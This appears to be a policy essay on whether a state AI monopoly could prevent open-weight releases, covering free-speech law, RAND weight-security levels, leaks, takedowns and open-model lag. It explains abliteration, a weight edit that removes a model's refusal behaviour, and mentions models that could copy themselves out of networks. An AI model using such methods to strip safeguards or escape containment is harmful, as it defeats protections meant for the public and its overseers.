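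In 1965 the Supreme Court set conditions for film censorship in Freedman v. Maryland. The censor had to act quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the law did not protect it. In 2002, in a case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Court asked for less when a scheme ignores the content of speech: clear standards and effective review by judges. Nobody knows which approach would apply to weights. A cautious Congress would therefore include at least these safeguards:

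1. Published criteria that let a developer predict the result, for example scores on named tests of hacking or biological ability.
2. A short deadline for every stage of review, including any referral to the president.
3. Permission to publish if officials miss the deadline, unless they have asked a court to block the release.
4. A quick decision by a judge, with the burden of proof on the government and private hearings for secret evidence.
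5. No power to refuse a licence because of a model's opinions or its developer's politics.
6. An exemption for research papers and ordinary source code.

Vagle proposed in October 2026 that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This would be a sensible precaution, because a judge who decided that weights were speech might otherwise strike down the whole scheme, perhaps just before the release of a dangerous model. Clear criteria and quick decisions would also make the scheme fairer to developers, even if weights turned out not to be speech. The government would lose some flexibility, because it would have to disclose its tests and defend each refusal with evidence.

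The methods the federal government used in 2026 would not meet these conditions. The voluntary review system uses a classified threshold, so a developer cannot be sure whether a model qualifies. The June letter to Anthropic came without warning and set no public standard for models to meet. If officials sent a similar letter to stop the start-up's upload, the start-up's lawyers would compare the letter to the rules in Bernstein, although they could cite that opinion only for its reasoning.

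### What a monopoly could avoid, and what it could not

A monopoly has one legal advantage over a ban on publication, because it forbids outsiders to train frontier models. The government could describe this as a limit on an industrial process that uses huge amounts of electricity and thousands of chips. Most judges would probably find that further from speech than an order not to upload a file. But Paradis thinks strict scrutiny should apply to laws on the size and development of language models as well as their release. He has some support from a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, which shows that restricting the means of publication can violate the First Amendment too. However, that tax singled out the press, while a limit on training would apply to every kind of company.

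Exclusive licensing is more vulnerable to legal challenge than non-exclusive licensing. If a court decided that the First Amendment covered training or releasing models, the government would find it hard to justify denying a licence to a company with a perfect safety record.

A training ban would also not cover people who publish models they didn't train, such as an American who posts a copy of a Chinese model. To stop them, Congress would need a rule against publication itself, which would again raise the question of whether weights are speech.

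Research papers are much better protected than weights, because they express ideas in words and equations. The State Department first told Bernstein he needed a licence to publish his paper, but conceded in 1995 that its rules did not restrict it. Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to publish weights, but he does not extend that argument to academic research or readable source code. So a monopoly could not easily prevent an American university from publishing a cheaper way to train models, which developers abroad could then use. The government would have more control over people who joined the project, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the CIA could enforce a former officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication.

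The First Amendment would not oblige the project to publish its own model. It limits the government's power to silence other people, but does not give the public a general right to government files. Congress created such a right in the Freedom of Information Act, with an exception for properly classified material. A state laboratory could therefore keep its weights private without justifying this under either level of scrutiny. Private firms working under exclusive licences, however, keep their First Amendment rights. A firm might challenge a condition that forbade it to publish, though if it depended on the government for its licence, it would have good reason not to sue.

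## Whether a government project could keep its own weights secret

A state laboratory could lawfully refuse to publish its weights, but it would also have to stop others from stealing them. The best-equipped spy agencies might succeed even against a well-run project. The thief could then release the weights openly or keep them secret.

### How weights get out

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many depend on an insider, such as an employee who copies the file for money or under blackmail, or a foreign agent who gets hired. Thieves can also go through a supplier of software, chips or air conditioning, which may have access to the network or the building. Outsiders can break in by exploiting a software flaw or using a stolen password. Sometimes the owner makes theft easier by setting up a server wrongly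 or leaving a spare copy on a less protected machine. Because even a perfect firewall wouldn't stop a bribed engineer from copying the file, a project has to guard against all of these methods at once.

The two best-known public leaks of model weights seem to have come from people outside the company who had received the weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. A national project would run the same risk if it gave copies to military units, contractors or licensed companies.

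### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it should stop. Each level also includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multi-factor login; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
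| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading spy agencies and state-sponsored hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers of defence |

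The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

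Since then a non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, has begun working out the details. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to adopt it within six months of deciding to. Preparations have to start now because secure buildings and chips take years to design and make.

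Under the draft, the weights would sit in enclaves on a network with no outside connection. A physical limit on outgoing data would make the weights slow to steal even if other defences failed. If an enclave let out 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file would take almost four months to copy out. But a model with many users has to send out far more data than that. A million people each receiving 50 tokens a second would need about 200 megabytes a second in total, and a thief who could use that much capacity could copy the whole file in under an hour and a half.

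A project that did not offer its models to the public would therefore have a security advantage over a company that does. It would lose much of this advantage if it sold access over the internet, as some designs for a national project propose.

The draft would also be awkward for a project formed by merging companies. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and large amounts of data have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. The project might then have to choose between training a model on all the chips it inherited and protecting that model at the highest level.

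### How well companies protect weights now

Outsiders have little evidence about this, because companies don't publicly report where they stand on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI after RAND's report, the speaker mentioned that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expected this to become rarer. A company that allowed this would not meet even SL2.

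In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It aimed them mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop a determined government. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, so both companies are interested in the highest security level, but presumably neither has reached it.

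Government ownership would not solve some of the remaining problems. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protections, and commercial chips aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. A national project would have to buy the same chips until manufacturers made better ones. The draft also covers models that might copy themselves out of the network, but doesn't yet include measures specifically against them.

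An essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes a national sprint towards SL5. It warns that AI models will increasingly help less well-funded hackers, so a company's weights could become easier to steal even if its defences stayed the same. The government could pay for such a sprint without taking over the industry.

### One project or several

Davidson and Hadshar are unsure whether a single project's weights would be safer, because the project would be better defended but also a bigger target. In a toy example from the discussion below their essay, three companies with 100 employees each become a government project with 1,000, giving spies many more people they could try to recruit.

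Several readers replied that this understated the case for one project. One argued that a group of companies is only as secure as its weakest member. Another illustrated a similar idea with made-up numbers. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing the weights of a single project. Against three companies it has to divide its effort, so its chance against each might fall to 33%. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For that combined chance to match the single project's 50%, the agency's chance against each company would have to fall to about 21%.

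This result depends heavily on the assumption that the attempts are independent. Companies that used the same chips and the same government-supplied defences would share many weaknesses, so attacks on them would tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance of losing any weights would stay at 33%, which is better than the single project's 50%. The calculation also treats the three companies' models as equally good. A government trying to catch up would gain less from stealing the weakest of the three, but if the concern is terrorists, the theft of any of them might be bad enough.

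Another reader objected to comparing the two arrangements at the same date, because a better-funded project would have a stronger model by then, and a stronger model is worth more effort to steal whoever owns it. This reader thought that if the models were equally capable, the incentive to steal would be the same and the single project would be better protected. The reply was that centralizing would itself show Beijing how important Washington considered AGI, so China would try harder to steal the weights.

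The most important reply to the readers was that several companies could receive the same protection. According to one estimate in the discussion, the US government could provide SL4 and perhaps SL5 security to between two and five projects. On this view, each project needs only enough security for the risks its model poses, even if a single project would be somewhat safer. Davidson and Hadshar admit that the government might find it hard to check compliance if it only set standards and left companies to meet them.

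They seem right about money and technical expertise, which a government could spread over a few sites. Vetting staff is harder. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private background checks can be good enough for SL5, or whether companies would need classified contracts or new laws. A state laboratory could require security clearances, but private defence contractors have employed cleared staff for decades, so a monopoly isn't necessary for vetting either.

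### Spies at Los Alamos and the leak of the NSA's tools

The Manhattan Project had very strict security. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, put the main bomb laboratory on a remote mesa at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and tried to limit what people knew to what their work required. Yet the project employed more than 100,000 people, and several with authorized access spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived as a teenager, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, also gave the Soviets secrets.

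The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, closely based on the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, one of the spies who had passed on that design, did not confess until January 1950. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. However, the Soviet government did not publish the designs, and it guarded its own bomb programme closely.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to post secret hacking tools from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, online. On 14 April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which broke into computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. On 12 May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers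 in 150 countries, according to RAND, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for WannaCry. In June 2017 a second attack, NotPetya, used the same tool and did more than $10 billion of damage. Investigators have never publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. The CIA had a similar leak in March 2017, when WikiLeaks published some of the agency's hacking tools. A jury later convicted a former CIA programmer of giving them to WikiLeaks.

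A leak of weights would be more like the NSA case. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions, but it still needed four years and a supply of plutonium to use them. EternalBlue was a finished tool that anyone could use once they had downloaded it, just as anyone with a suitable server could run leaked weights.

### Theft by a state and leaks to the public

A foreign government that stole the project's weights would have good reasons to keep them secret. The model would be more valuable while other countries lacked it, and publishing the weights would reveal the theft. If the government did keep them secret, the United States would lose some of its lead, but the monopoly would still have stopped the model's public release.

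A leak to a public website has the same effect as an open release, and it defeats the monopoly's aim in every version. An American model becomes public with its full capabilities, perhaps before officials have prepared any defences.

If a foreign government stole the weights, they could still become public. That government might post them to embarrass Washington, as some former officials suspected Russia of doing with the NSA's tools, or give them to one of its own companies, which could retrain the model and release it as its own. It would also have to protect its copy from leakers and other spies.

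Still, SL3 protects against most of the disgruntled employees, activists and criminals who seem most likely to publish weights. A government that cared mainly about preventing open release could therefore get much of what it wanted with weaker security than it would need against Chinese intelligence. SL3 doesn't require state ownership. It also doesn't guarantee that weights stay secret, as the CIA's experience with its own programmer shows.

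### Why methods leak more easily

A project could keep its weights in a few guarded rooms, but the methods behind them would also be in code, documents, messages and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, 2026) extends the five levels to methods and lists 44 ways they can leak. Workshop participants told the researchers that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Many engineers also need to understand a method to use it, whereas few need to copy the weights.

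The known thefts from AI companies fit this pattern. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data-centre software while working with Chinese technology companies. According to press reports, an intruder got into an OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and read what employees wrote about their technology, but didn't reach the systems that held the models. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI.

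Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it, much as Groves did. At the higher levels, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and conversation. These measures would slow research, which would be a particular problem for a project also trying to stay ahead of China.

Stolen weights can be used almost at once, while a stolen method is of little use without chips, data and engineers. But a method can improve every later model its new owner trains. Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral have the resources to use such a method, so a discovery leaked from the project could reappear in their open-weight models. Some methods for improving a finished model need so little compute that a small team could apply them to downloaded weights.

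Setting up the monopoly could spread methods abroad. Some researchers would refuse to work for the government, and others would fail to get clearance. Clearance is a serious concern because so many of the leading laboratories' technical staff were born in other countries. All the researchers who left would take what they knew with them. The United States has lost an expert this way before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

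## Why published weights cannot be recalled

Once a model's weights are on a public website, neither the developer nor a government can retrieve every copy. Removing the best-known copies can still reduce the number of people who use the model. This may be worthwhile for a government that wants less misuse, but it can't ensure that only the government's own project has the weights.

### How copies spread

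Copying a file is nearly free and leaves the original in place. Copies are identical, so someone who gets a model fifth-hand has exactly what the developer released.

A downloader can check that a copy of the weights is unaltered with a hash, a short string that software computes from a file's contents. The usual method, SHA-256, gives 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. In the early 2000s, record companies flooded file-sharing networks with damaged songs to frustrate users. A government could try the same with weights, but anyone who had the right hashes could reject the fakes.

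In peer-to-peer sharing, people download from one another instead of from a company's server. BitTorrent, the best-known system, splits a file into pieces, each with its own hash. A user who has received a few pieces starts passing them on while collecting the rest. The users' computers keep a shared directory of who has the file, so a newcomer needs only a short "magnet link" to join. A court can order a website to delete the link, but there is no central server to switch off.

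A torrent depends on people continuing to share it. Pirate Face, the site behind *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, makes torrents of models on Hugging Face and promises that nobody can ever take them down. But its home page has shown what appears to be only one person sharing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765-gigabyte model. For now, downloaders can also get the files from Hugging Face's servers, so these small groups have not had to keep a large model available alone. BitTorrent also reveals users' internet addresses to one another, and authorities could prosecute some of the people sharing a banned model.

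Ordinary websites that host copies are spread across several legal systems. Dragonfly (2026), which makes free software for distributing large files, describes Hugging Face and ModelScope as the two largest sources of AI model files. ModelScope belongs to Alibaba, a Chinese company, so an American court would have little power over it. After the White House restricted access to GPT-5.6, users in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, discussed what to do if Hugging Face were next. One of them suggested ModelScope and also described storing portable hard drives at a second site, which no takedown would affect.

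### Copying and running Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Digital Trends expected that size in *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files on Hugging Face are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes.

The format explains about half of the difference. According to the model's official description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company released the weights in MXFP4. This format uses four bits for each weight, plus an eight-bit scale shared by every 32 weights. That averages 4.25 bits per weight, or about 1.49 terabytes in total. The rest of the difference presumably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stored more precisely. Moonshot also used this format in the later stages of training, so the public did not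 get a degraded version.

Downloading 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit line, and the files fit on a two-terabyte portable drive. Sending one full copy from home takes almost three days at an upload speed of 50 megabits a second. If everyone with a copy kept sending at that speed, the number of copies could double every three days, and one copy could become about a thousand within a month.

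Few machines have enough fast memory to run K3 at a useful speed. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips, such as Nvidia's H200, has 1.128 terabytes, but K3 needs 1.56. One Hugging Face user has made a smaller version, *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by rounding most of the weights more coarsely, to an average of about 2.7 bits each. At 929 gigabytes, it would fit on that server and leave about 200 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. It probably performs somewhat worse than the original.

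| Hardware | Fast memory | Moonshot's files (1.56 TB) | Compressed version (0.93 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server with eight 80 GB chips | 0.64 TB | Too small | Too small |
| One server with eight 141 GB chips | 1.13 TB | Too small | Fits |
| Two linked servers with eight 141 GB chips each | 2.26 TB | Fits | Fits |
| One server with eight Nvidia B300 chips | Just over 2 TB | Fits | Fits |

Moonshot's page lists a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible. Such machines are far too expensive for most individuals to buy, but a small group could rent one.

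A patient user could also leave the weights on an ordinary drive. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, or about 55 gigabytes. A drive that reads seven gigabytes a second would take about eight seconds to read them, so a 500-token answer would take more than an hour. Keeping the most frequently used parts in memory would speed this up, though probably not enough for a task that needs thousands of steps.

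Most people who want to use K3 don't need to download it. According to Willison, OpenRouter was offering it from seven providers on the day of its release. As long as those services stay open, the cost of hardware keeps few people from using the model. That cost matters more for someone whose requests a hosting company might notice and report.

### What a takedown notice reaches

In the United States, the usual way to get a file removed from a website is to send a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The notice is a copyright owner's claim that a particular file infringes its rights. If the site removes the file promptly, it generally avoids liability for what its user did. The user can object, and the site can then restore the file after about two weeks unless the owner sues. Most sites prefer to remove a file rather than dispute the claim. In 2023, GitHub, the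 main site for sharing code, took down 20,517 projects in response to DMCA notices, according to TorrentFreak (2024).

A takedown notice has to identify the material to be removed, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks copyright owners to be as specific as possible. A notice to GitHub has no effect on a copy of the same file on another site, in a torrent or on someone's drive. The owner has to find each public copy and write to its host, and some foreign hosts ignore American notices.

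The system also assumes that the sender owns a copyright, and no court seems to have decided whether copyright can cover model weights. American copyright protects original works by human authors. Developers can argue that they choose the training data and design the model, and that weights fit the law's broad definition of a computer program, which includes instructions a computer uses indirectly. Opponents can argue that an automated process sets the weights and that copyright does not cover methods or systems, however much they cost to develop. The second argument looks somewhat stronger, because no person chooses any of the numbers. European law separately protects investment in some databases, but only if people can look up the items individually, and a single weight means nothing on its own.

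A weak claim can still get a file removed, since sites usually act without waiting for a court. The introduction to GitHub's public archive of notices quotes research finding that legal letters often silence people whether or not the claims have merit. But a developer whose claim failed in court would lose its simplest way to remove copies from American sites. It might sue the leaker for breach of contract or trade secret theft, but strangers who downloaded the torrent never signed the contract, and the weights are no longer secret once anyone can download them.

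Copyright would be even less useful to a state laboratory trying to remove copies of its weights. American law gives no copyright to works that federal employees create as part of their jobs, so if government scientists trained the model, the laboratory could not send valid DMCA takedown notices for its weights. Contractors and licensed companies could own a copyright, if weights can be copyrighted at all. A state laboratory would have to rely on other laws, such as those on espionage or classified information, and foreign websites would have less reason to comply with those.

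Copyright also wouldn't help remove models that developers publish on purpose. Moonshot wants people to download Kimi K3, and the US government can't send a copyright takedown notice on its behalf. To make Hugging Face remove K3 against Moonshot's wishes, the government would need a law or order directed at the site.

### Leaked and withdrawn models

On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers under a non-commercial licence, someone posted a BitTorrent link to them on the message board 4chan. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's own AI model. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the four versions totalled only about 235 gigabytes and that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. By 10 March the programmer Georgi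 Gerganov had published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about llama-dl, a script for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the notice to the script and all the copies users had made of it on the site, 403 repositories in total. The torrent was unaffected. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member osanseviero announced a similar request from Meta and invited both sides to discuss it in public. The notices probably discouraged businesses more than hobbyists, because a company that built a product on leaked weights would have been easy to sue. They mattered little after July 2023, when Meta released the stronger Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

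When one of Mistral's models leaked in January 2024, the company did not try to have it removed. An anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, to Hugging Face on 28 January. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He commented on its page that the uploader "might consider attribution". Users converted the compressed weights into a format suitable for further training and began to make their own versions.

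A team of Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and took it down about a day later, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic answers. By then other people had copied the weights, which they put back online, and hosting companies offered the largest version for a long time afterwards. Microsoft had little legal basis for objecting because it had released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants permissions that the owner generally cannot revoke.

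In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment companies that it would ban models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. The announcement gave users time to organize and save the models, and they then uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many such models are small add-ons to a larger model, which makes them much easier to save than Kimi K3. A separate Hugging Face account, Machine Learning Backup, keeps copies of models that their creators have deleted.

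The best-known AI leak of 2026 exposed source code but no weights. On 31 March, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, its programming tool, and sent it to a public site from which developers install software, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The file revealed about 1,900 source files. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the cause was human error in packaging the release, not a security breach. Weights could leak through a similar mistake, although staff would be more likely to notice them because they can take up a terabyte.

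Some takedowns in 2026 concerned altered versions of already public models. After a legal notice from Meta, the Heretic project, which makes software for removing models' refusals, deleted its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Anyone with the original Llama weights could use the project's software to make similar versions.

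In early October Hugging Face removed a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that in November the site still hosted another GLM-5.3 without its safeguards from the same creator, though users had to accept certain conditions to get it. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it had removed one and left others. Its policy bans models designed for unauthorized access or for generating malicious code, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either.

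### Older files that people tried to suppress

Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in the United States in June 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. No court ordered its removal, but in 1993 the government began a criminal investigation into whether he had exported a munition without a licence, which it closed in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the source code as a book, since the export rules did not cover books. The rules had more effect on ordinary software. For years American companies shipped foreign versions of their web browsers with deliberately weak encryption, and most people used what came with the browser, although anyone who cared enough could get PGP.

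DeCSS, the program for unlocking DVDs at issue in the Corley case, appeared in October 1999. In January 2000 a New York judge ordered Corley to remove it from his magazine's website, and in August the judge also banned him from linking to other copies. By then hundreds of sites had it. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts, and one rewrote it as haiku. A French group later distributed its own code for playing encrypted DVDs. But the film studios used the same law to keep copying products out of American shops. In 2004 a court ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and the company then closed.

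In April 2007 the body that licensed the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs demanded that websites remove a 16-byte key that helped people unlock the discs. The news-sharing site Digg deleted posts containing the key on 1 May, but its users posted it so many times that Digg gave up the same day. A Google search for the key found about 9,400 pages that afternoon and nearly 300,000 the next morning. Changing the key for future discs helped the licensing body more than its legal letters did, though people cracked the new key before those discs reached the shops. A model developer can't make a similar change, because published weights work without a key.

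Defense Distributed put the files for its plastic pistol, the Liberator, online in early May 2013. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. On 8 May the State Department told the company to take the files down while officials considered whether it had broken export rules. The company complied, but copies were already on The Pirate Bay, a torrent site. It kept the files off its own site until July 2018, when it settled with the government and posted them again. A judge blocked them within days. Removing the files made them slightly harder to find, and anyone who wanted to make the gun still needed a printer and some skill.

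In these cases, copies multiplied fastest when the file was small and the attempt to remove it became a public fight. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, and far fewer people have room for a file that large. If Moonshot had withdrawn it within an hour of its release, someone with a one-gigabit connection would have downloaded less than a third of it. But large organizations have much faster connections, and one complete copy would have been enough to start a torrent.

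### How much removal achieves

The best argument for takedowns is that most people use the easiest source. Pirate Face's home page shows about 497,000 downloads of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, apparently from Hugging Face, and one person sharing its torrent. If Hugging Face deleted the model, many users would probably switch to another model rather than learn to use BitTorrent. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that it was "not altogether helpful" for Hugging Face to offer such models to everyone, though determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves.

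How much removing published weights reduces harm depends on who does the harm. Thousands of people with no special skill make fake sexual images, and many of them would give up if the tools became harder to find. A criminal group planning a serious attack is more motivated. It needs only one copy, can spend a week looking for it, and can check it against a published hash. A biological attack might need only one capable group, and deleting the weights from the main sites would hardly slow that group down.

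Removal also creates a new risk, because people who can't find the official files may download malware instead. In May 2026 an impostor on Hugging Face copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model for finding personal information in text. The impostor's installation script installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the page reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. The attackers may have inflated the count. The genuine model was easy to find at the time, so the danger would presumably be greater if only unofficial copies existed.

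Defenders who obey the law would also lose access before criminals did. Zhipu presents GLM-5.3 as useful for defence and offers to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the government ordered a model offline, a company's lawyers might forbid its security team to use it, while a ransomware gang could keep using it.

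### What happens to a model after people download it

Old weights lose some of their value as better models appear. Few people would use the first LLaMA now, because much smaller models are better at almost everything. In hacking, an old model also becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find. But the model's abilities don't decline. If a model could explain how to make a dangerous virus, the explanation would still work ten years later.

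Some old models even become more useful, though the original files don't change, because people write better software for running them, find ways to compress them, and train them further on new data. Chips with more memory will also make a model of Kimi K3's size cheaper to run, so hardware costs will become less of a barrier over time.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards long after its release, by fine-tuning it or by a quicker method called abliteration, which needs no further training. Abliteration relies on work published in 2024 by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gave a single direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. If *r* is a vector of length one in that direction and *W* is one of the weight matrices that add to this activity, the user replaces *W* with *W*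 − *rr*ᵀ*W*. This subtracts the part of the matrix's output that lies along *r*. After the same change to all such matrices, the model can no longer easily represent the signal to refuse.

Stokel-Walker reports that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. He also reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, after the researchers had removed its restrictions, it complied with every harmful request. Zhipu had conceded when it announced the release that it could not control how people modified the weights.

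A developer can correct a hosted model for all its users at once, as Anthropic did when it brought Fable back with extra safeguards. With an open model, the developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Ding and Anderson reported, but anyone who wanted those abilities could keep using the old Kimi K3.

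## How much time a monopoly would buy

Since nobody can recall published weights and American law doesn't bind foreign developers, a monopoly would mostly delay the public's access to dangerous capabilities. In most 2026 estimates, open models trail the best closed ones by three to seven months. Extra months would help most against cyberattacks, and only if defenders could use the closed models in the meantime.

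### Measuring the open-weight lag

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests. They find the first closed model that did at least as well as a given open one and count the months between the two releases. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis index in June. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, so Z.ai would not necessarily catch up with it in another 3.4 months.

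In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That gap equals eight points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The models then attacked a simulated company network called The Last Ones, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

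AISI estimated that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and itself behind the frontier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs similar tests. In July, it compared GLM-5.2 with American models, both overall and on hacking (CAISI, 2026). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, gives the newest cyber estimate and covers GLM-5.3.

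| Published | Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, cited by Özcan and colleagues | Several kinds of task | 5 to 22 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
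| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. It suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Other errors make open models look further behind than they are. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse, and AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested.

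These estimates are for large models that need a server. People with only a gaming computer have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year (*Open-weight models*).

### What a longer lag would gain

Let *F* be the date a capability first appears in any model, and *L* the lag before it appears in an open-weight model. The capability becomes open at *F* + *L*. If a monopoly changes these values to *F*′ and *L*′, it delays public access by (*F*′ + *L*′) − (*F* + *L*). If the first date stays the same, the delay is *L*′ − *L*, so a rise in the lag from four months to ten delays access by six months.

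A monopoly might change when a capability first appears. A project that pooled the country's chips could reach it sooner, while one slowed by security rules and bureaucracy could reach it later. The table works through invented cases for a capability that would otherwise appear in January 2028.

| Case | First appears | Lag | Becomes open | Delay for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monopoly | January 2028 | 4 months | May 2028 | None |
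| Monopoly, same first date | January 2028 | 10 months | November 2028 | 6 months |
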